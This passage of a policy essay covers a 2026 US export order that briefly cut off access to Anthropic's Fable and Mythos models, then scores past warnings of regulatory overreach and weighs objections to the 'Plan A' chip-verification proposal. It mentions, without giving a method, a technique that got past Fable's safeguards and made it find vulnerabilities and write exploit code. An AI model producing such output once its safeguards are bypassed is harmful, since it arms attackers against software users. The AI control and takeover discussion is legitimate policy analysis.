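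Anthropic had asked for government power of this kind, though not in this form. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) reports that two days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not follow such a process.

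### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Officials had never used one this broadly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written by a law professor, calls Lutnick's letter the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

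The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department can set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it can require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreign national, so a Canadian would have needed a licence even though the rules associate the military intelligence risk with other countries.

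The larger difficulty is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The model's weights fit the law well, and an engineer who shows them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco probably makes a deemed export. But a customer never sees the weights, because the model runs on the company's servers and sends back only its answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a "release" of the model. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

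Mayer Brown adds that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote use under that law. The department would have trouble reconciling its opinions with a claim that it already had this power. The bill itself doesn't prove that the department lacked the power, since legislators sometimes spell out what an agency can already do.

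The government has two possible replies. The first is that access gradually gives away some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But by the same reasoning, object code would count as a controlled release, and under the rules it doesn't. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers could be controlled technology, as instructions for building a cyberweapon might be. That would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on harmless requests such as planning a holiday, and the letter named the models, not their answers.

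Officials had known for years that deemed-export rules could disrupt American companies. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy under President Biden, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that his colleagues generally exempted controls on emerging technology from those rules for that reason.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the statute's consultation process for emerging technology and whether other available models had the same abilities (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

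Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave Lutnick this power and that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of such economic importance. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, so officials could issue a similar one again.

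### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export order as a last resort.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said the technique had led Fable to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

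Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said "it was based on our evaluation of the risks", and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published any.

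Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that after enough such talk "eventually a government takes you at your word".

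Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, is more charitable in *The Anthropic episode*. He accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington meant to cut off its European allies. Neither point settles whether a worldwide ban was proportionate.

### Getting the models back

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

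In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to important new models and computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks more harmless coding requests too, so ordinary users are still slightly worse off.

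The government reversed itself in 18 days, compared with about eight years for the main encryption controls. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and a long shutdown could have frightened investors across the American AI industry. The tuberculosis researchers whose grants NIH halted in 2025 had no such leverage and waited more than a year.

The episode also changed how companies see the voluntary system. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). No export order required this. In July Kessler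 told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Kahn argues in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that the United States now has a licensing regime that it doesn't want to admit to, and Kessler's remark supports him.

Some of the predicted damage is harder to judge. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it locked most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70%. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order exempted.

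They also point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. There is still a risk that foreign customers will look for other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* notes that buyers will accept an inferior product if the better one may disappear.

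### Whether anyone saw it coming

The 2023 and 2024 warnings were about new AI rules, and none of those described here mentioned export law. Rozenshtein, Rasser and the *Harvard Law Review* essay don't name anyone who had predicted the order, but this is weak evidence because they were explaining the law, not looking for old forecasts.

The closest warning came from Ken Glueck, an executive at the software company Oracle. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which limited exports of advanced chips by country and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Glueck protested that the government was applying "draconian new regulations" to the commercial cloud, according to The Standard's *Tech industry slams Biden's new AI chip rules*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have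 stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the same department restricted a service that Anthropic sells through the cloud, though under a different rule and a different president than Glueck had expected.

Volokh's account of how an existing power makes the next step easier fits the case better than any of the warnings about AI laws. Congress had passed the export statute in 2018, so Lutnick needed only a letter to act. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that lawyers had accepted since the encryption disputes that officials could control code, and that the new step was to treat a running service like a shipment.

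Other officials have used older laws. Prosecutors won convictions against the plague researcher Thomas Butler for fraud and export offences, and Italy suspended ChatGPT under the GDPR. But older laws are bound to dominate the record on AI so far, because the new AI laws have hardly had time to apply, and this could change by 2030.

People draw opposite lessons from the order. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would check a claimed danger within 72 hours, impose only temporary and proportionate limits, and publish its reasons. He thinks this would be harder to abuse than a system that depends on which chief executive can call which cabinet secretary. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns against giving government a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone finds a vulnerability. Both could be right. A new agency would restrain officials only if Congress also stopped them from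 using export law this way. Otherwise they would have two ways to withdraw a model. SB 53 was already in force in June, and Trump had just disclaimed licensing, yet neither prevented the order.

### The chip rules of January 2026

The chip rules of January 2026 are less heavy than Scott Alexander suggested when he cited them as a heavy regulation that nobody protested against. The Commerce Department had previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The new rule allows case-by-case approval, according to Mayer Brown (2026), so its checks are conditions on sales that had been almost impossible.

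The conditions are still demanding. Sales of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales to American customers, an outside laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026). Exporters must also list intended remote users in countries such as China, Belarus and Cuba. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns clients about the paperwork and the legal risk of certifying it.

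Chipmakers had little reason to fight a rule that reopened a large market, and they had protested loudly against Biden's stricter rule a year earlier. Complaints about the 2026 policy came from people who wanted tighter controls. McGuire objected in June that Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes let China obtain the chips used to make such models. Alexander may be right that nobody called the rule dystopian, but that mainly shows that companies accept intrusive checks when they get something in return.

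### Scores

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 would send developers to jail (Y Combinator, 2024) | Cannot be tested | Legislators removed the perjury clause, and Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 1047 would end open models and drive start-ups away (critics, 2024) | Cannot be tested | The bill never took effect, and SB 53 is much milder |
| The 2023 order would keep new companies out of the market (NetChoice, 2023) | Cannot be tested | Trump revoked it within fifteen months |
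| The 2023 order would greatly expand federal power over innovation (NetChoice, 2023) | Came true by another route | The expansion came through export law, after the order had gone |
| The diffusion rule would put harsh controls on the commercial cloud (Glueck, 2025) | Came true by another route, for 18 days | Commerce abandoned the rule, then restricted Anthropic's models by letter |
| The government would not require licences for AI models (Trump's order, 2 June 2026) | Did not come true | Lutnick required one ten days later |
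| The standard behind the June order would halt all new frontier models if officials applied it to everyone (Anthropic, 2026) | Cannot be tested | Officials did not apply it to everyone |
| Many Chinese-born researchers would go home (Marcus, 2026) | Cannot be tested | The controls ended quickly, and nobody has published figures |

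## How much weight a new warning about AI deserves

The six disputes, from encryption to frontier AI, produced 47 overreach predictions. Eight come from the encryption dispute. Critics predicted that officials would apply arms law to small programs, that programmers would go to prison, that key escrow would become compulsory and that the government would gain access to private messages. They also predicted that foreign firms would supply what American firms could not, that networks would gain weak points and, in two separate forecasts, that the economy would lose billions of dollars. The other 39 come from the tables of scores. The count excludes five reassurances, such as Elizabeth Denham's about maximum fines, because they predicted that a rule would do little harm. It also excludes Reason magazine's guess that politicians would ignore scientists.

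| Type of claim | Came true | Came true by another route | Averted after the rule was changed | Did not come true | Cannot be tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Growth | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Cost | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Over-compliance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 14 | 47 |

The cost row includes predictions that firms or researchers would leave and that computers would become less secure. Sorting the predictions required judgement, and another scorer could reasonably put several of them in a different row.

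### From counts to percentages

Dividing successes by cases gives silly answers when there are few cases. Three failures and no successes would give a chance of 0%, which nobody should believe after three tries. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

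The formula comes from assuming at the start that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The estimate is the average of these rates, each weighted by how well it explains the results.

The calculation leaves out predictions that nobody can test. Averted predictions are harder to handle. Suppose that critics made 12 testable predictions, of which 3 came true and 4 were averted. The calculation adds one hit and one miss to the record, so the estimate is 4/14 (29%) if the averted predictions count as misses and 8/14 (57%) if they count as hits.

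The real counts give a similar spread. Of the 33 testable predictions, 14 came true in some way, so the estimate is 15/35, or 43%. Adding the 6 averted predictions raises it to 21/35, or 60%. Counting only the 9 that came true roughly as the author described lowers it to 10/35, or 29%.

| Type of claim | Testable cases | Averted cases count as misses | Averted cases count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
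| Scope | 10 | 42% | 75% |
| Penalty | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Growth | 7 | 56% | 67% |
| Cost | 7 | 56% | 67% |
| Over-compliance | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| All | 33 | 43% | 60% |

Which column to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a predicted harm will happen should count averted cases as misses, because critics will object to the next rule too, and officials may listen again. A legislator deciding whether to adopt a draft unchanged should use the right-hand column. Its figures are probably too high even for that purpose, since nobody knows whether officials would have applied the old wording as the critics feared.

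### Why the percentages are rough

Even if these 33 cases were a fair and independent sample, there are so few that Laplace's assumptions would put the true overall rate between about 27% and 59%, counting averted cases as misses. For penalty claims alone, the range is about 4% to 58%, and one more success would raise the estimate for them from 25% to 33%.

The cases are also not independent. Three of the five failed penalty claims concerned GDPR fines, and they failed for much the same reason: regulators imposed far smaller fines than the law allowed. If those three count as one case, the estimate for penalty claims rises to 33%. Similarly, three of the four averted scope claims concerned the EU's AI Act.

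People remember these disputes because they were fierce, and fierce disputes may not be typical. Organised critics probably win more changes to a rule, which would inflate the number of cases in the averted column.

A count also gives every success equal weight, so a German nursery blacking out children's faces in photo albums counted as much as the NSA weakening an international encryption standard. Seven of the 14 successes were small, partial or short-lived. If those seven didn't count as successes, the overall estimate would be 8/35, or 23%, so a warning of severe and lasting harm deserves less initial belief than a warning of an annoyance.

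The over-compliance row is the most misleading. Its 40% rests on three testable predictions, but most of the over-compliance in these disputes happened without anyone having warned of it, so the figure probably understates how often over-compliance happens.

Official reassurances did no better than the warnings. Four of the five can be tested, and only Denham's held up. The promises about hacking tools, pathogen research and the licensing of AI models failed. Four cases are too few to show that officials are less reliable than critics, but an official's promise is a poor reason to dismiss a warning.

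### What Plan A would require

Plan A, the chip-tracking proposal that Scott Alexander defended, is a useful test because people are still arguing about it and no government has adopted it. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published on 9 July 2026. They expect companies to build AI that is smarter than humans in every way within one to ten years, and they fear this will cause human extinction or give a tiny group control of the world. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

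The main rules are these:

- Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them must register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers need permission to resell.
- Data centres must be secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI must publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they are running.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them remotely.
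- Companies publish almost all their research, but after 2030 they may not train new open-weight models.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the publication rule would let the public see roughly whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments.

Most AI chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records could help trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of the chips. Alexander says in the post that some of his writing went into the plan, though he isn't a listed author, so he is not a neutral defender.

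Plan A's authors call it a recommendation and don't expect it to happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15%, and that they give the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Warnings about Plan A therefore concern what it would do if governments adopted it. If adoption has a 10% chance and a feared harm would follow 56% of the time, the overall chance of that harm is less than 6%. But someone deciding whether to support the plan should use the 56%, which is the chance of harm if the plan is adopted.

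### Surveillance

The word "dystopia" is too vague to score, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, makes a more specific claim. It warns that the taps inspectors would put on data centres to verify the agreement would let governments read what people type into AI systems and what they get back. The plan includes a promise that some services will keep no record of users' conversations. But this full protection is limited to computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about one-millionth of the total, while up to 100 billion are allowed without it. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate penalties for a country that cheats on the slowdown but none for a government that breaks its privacy promise.

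One of the authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives, in which fewer companies control the best AI and the public sees less of what they do. The author also said the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much stronger privacy protection, a substantial concession that suggests the authors could meet two of the main objections without abandoning the plan.

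In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that companies already watch their users. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's ChatGPT conversations, and the company decided not to. But a company that sometimes reports a customer is different from a government with its own equipment in every data centre.

The claim can be scored if someone predicts that, within ten years of installing the taps, a government will use them to read the conversations of people it doesn't suspect of breaking the agreement. That is a growth claim, with a starting estimate of 56%. Eugene Volokh's "cheaper next step" is a reason to raise the estimate, since the equipment would already be there. The encryption dispute is another, since the government dropped its demand for spare keys and got access to private messages by other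 means.

### Licences for home computers

Some people worry that the government would eventually require a licence to own a laptop or phone, which is a claim about the scope of regulation. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary devices don't contain one. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly.

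The starting estimate for scope claims is 42%, but the licence claim deserves less because it has no support in the text. The two scope claims that failed outright, that the GDPR would stop dentists from ringing patients and that it would make deep learning illegal, also misread the law.

A milder version of the warning does have support. If world production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, the plan would redesign their chips so they could not train AI, limit production through tradable permits, or both. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s even without an AI boom. So the plan allows higher prices or altered chips for ordinary buyers.

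The bigger risk comes later. Alexander accepts that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that the agreement stops working once university-grade computers can train a dangerous model. He says that halting this process entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the authors want to finish within a couple of decades. If they don't, a government that still believed in the danger would have a strong reason to extend the controls to smaller machines.

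### Concentrated power

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes the broadest objection. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the authors' reply, quotes him as arguing that the worst horrors of the past usually came from states, and that the plan's inspections would catch countries that cheat but would not stop governments from abusing their new powers.

The authors answer that the government already has these powers. A president can take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. They say publishing the research would spread power by letting companies in other countries catch up. They expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. In the discussion below the reply, an author conceded that the plan gives governments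 a larger role in AI than they have now, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

The first answer is weaker than it looks. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that officials could shut off a model within hours, but they backed down after 18 days. A power that is legally doubtful and politically damaging to use is easier to resist than one written into a treaty.

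Governments might also adopt only part of the plan. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and skip publishing research. A commenter on the July critique argued that every plan for sharing power has a near-identical version in which the people running it keep the power, and that they would always prefer that version. "Always" is too strong, because voters and courts sometimes intervene. But something similar happened with the pathogen rules, when officials turned a 2012 list of experiments to review into a 2026 list of experiments to stop funding. This is another growth claim, and the officials' incentives are a reason to go above 56%.

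### Open models, remote shut-off and cost

Plan A explicitly calls for an end to new open-weight models, so the question is how much would be lost. Alexander doubts that companies would give models away even without the plan once training one costs $10 billion. Plan A favours publishing research over releasing weights, partly because people can inspect training code more easily than a file of numbers, and partly because criminals can cheaply strip the safeguards from a finished model. A government might also restrict open models without Plan A. Masnick (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration had considered limiting them, and that most of the AI industry had signed a protest letter organised by Nvidia.

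The remote shut-off raises a kind of penalty claim, because one country could use it to halt the other's data centres in an unrelated quarrel. Penalty claims have the lowest starting estimate, 25%, but earlier ones are a poor comparison here. The regulators who kept GDPR fines small did not want to destroy the companies they regulated, whereas the United States and China are rivals. Friedman warns that in a crisis each side might strike first for fear of losing its own data centres. According to the July critique, radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project would be disagreement among experts.

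Claims about cost are the least useful on either side. Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued in 2024 that AI regulation is unsafe, opposes giving up property rights to buy time for problems nobody knows how to solve. The authors forecast that under their plan the US government could pay every citizen the equivalent of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Ten of the 17 cost claims in the table can't be tested, and these probably can't be either, since no one will see the same decade with and without the plan.

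| Objection to Plan A | Type of claim | Starting estimate | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments would use the taps to read ordinary conversations | Growth | 56% | Up, because the equipment would already exist and abuse would carry no penalty |
| People would need a licence for a home computer | Scope | 42% | Down, at least until much smaller machines can train dangerous models |
| Governments would keep the controls and drop the publication of research | Growth | 56% | Up, because officials would gain from it |
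| One country would halt the other's data centres in an unrelated dispute | Penalty | 25% | Unclear, because regulators and rival states behave differently |
| The slowdown would cost too much | Cost | 56% | Of little use, because most such claims can't be tested |

These estimates count a warning as wrong if the overreach was averted. Plan A is still a draft, so adding limits now, such as penalties for misusing the taps, could lower several of the estimates.

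### Reasons to take warnings about AI more seriously

The July critique argues that people will soon use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so access to AI systems would give a government access to nearly everything. This is a good reason to expect more harm from a badly written AI rule than from the old limits on hacking tools. But almost every organisation also uses encryption and personal data, and the table already includes the record of the rules on both.

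The speed of AI progress is a stronger reason to take a new warning seriously. The United States took about eight years to lift its main encryption controls, and NIH took about six to relax most of its recombinant DNA guidelines. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin points out that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A rule that takes eight years to correct could be wrong for several generations of the technology.

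A system that two rivals design to resist cheating could also be unusually hard to loosen. The United States needed nearly two years to get the Wassenaar members, most of them friendly, to narrow their wording on hacking tools. Under Plan A, both countries would have to agree to raise the limit on AI abilities, so either could block the change. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as "keeping the whole thing reversible", but they are referring to the development of AI, and dismantling the inspections would be a separate task.

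Arms agreements do end, however. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. By the authors' own 48% figure, Plan A might not last either. But the taps and registers would still be there if the treaty collapsed, and each government could keep using them at home without foreign inspectors watching.

### Reasons to take them less seriously

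The percentages cover the harm that rules do but not the harm they prevent. Suppose a plan would remove a 5% chance of catastrophe but had a 50% chance of leading to serious abuse. It would be worth adopting if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the abuse. If the plan had only an even chance of lasting long enough to work, the catastrophe would have to be more than twenty times as bad. Human extinction is easily that much worse than higher chip prices or unfair inspections, but it might not be that much worse than a permanent dictatorship, which some people consider nearly as bad.

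The argument depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Buterin as saying he would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's authors if he were sure superintelligence was coming by 2030. He isn't sure of either. Mowshowitz believes superintelligence probably is coming soon, but agrees Plan A would be a very large mistake if it isn't. The supporters' forecasts of danger also need to be checked against what happened. The scientists at Asilomar feared cancer-causing bacteria that never appeared, while the danger of anthrax was real.

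Another reason to discount the warnings is that governments may impose something worse if they have no plan. Mowshowitz compares the situation to early 2020, when lockdowns seemed unthinkable and better planning would have been very valuable. The order against Anthropic was improvised in this way. But a prepared plan can also go wrong if governments rush it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) says that the technical tools for checking data centres aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down many data centres. Plan A's first version could therefore be much cruder than the one proposed.

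Several proposals try to avoid relying on either view. Friedman recommends starting with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side can withdraw. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks proved unlikely, and warns against creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. Buterin suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.
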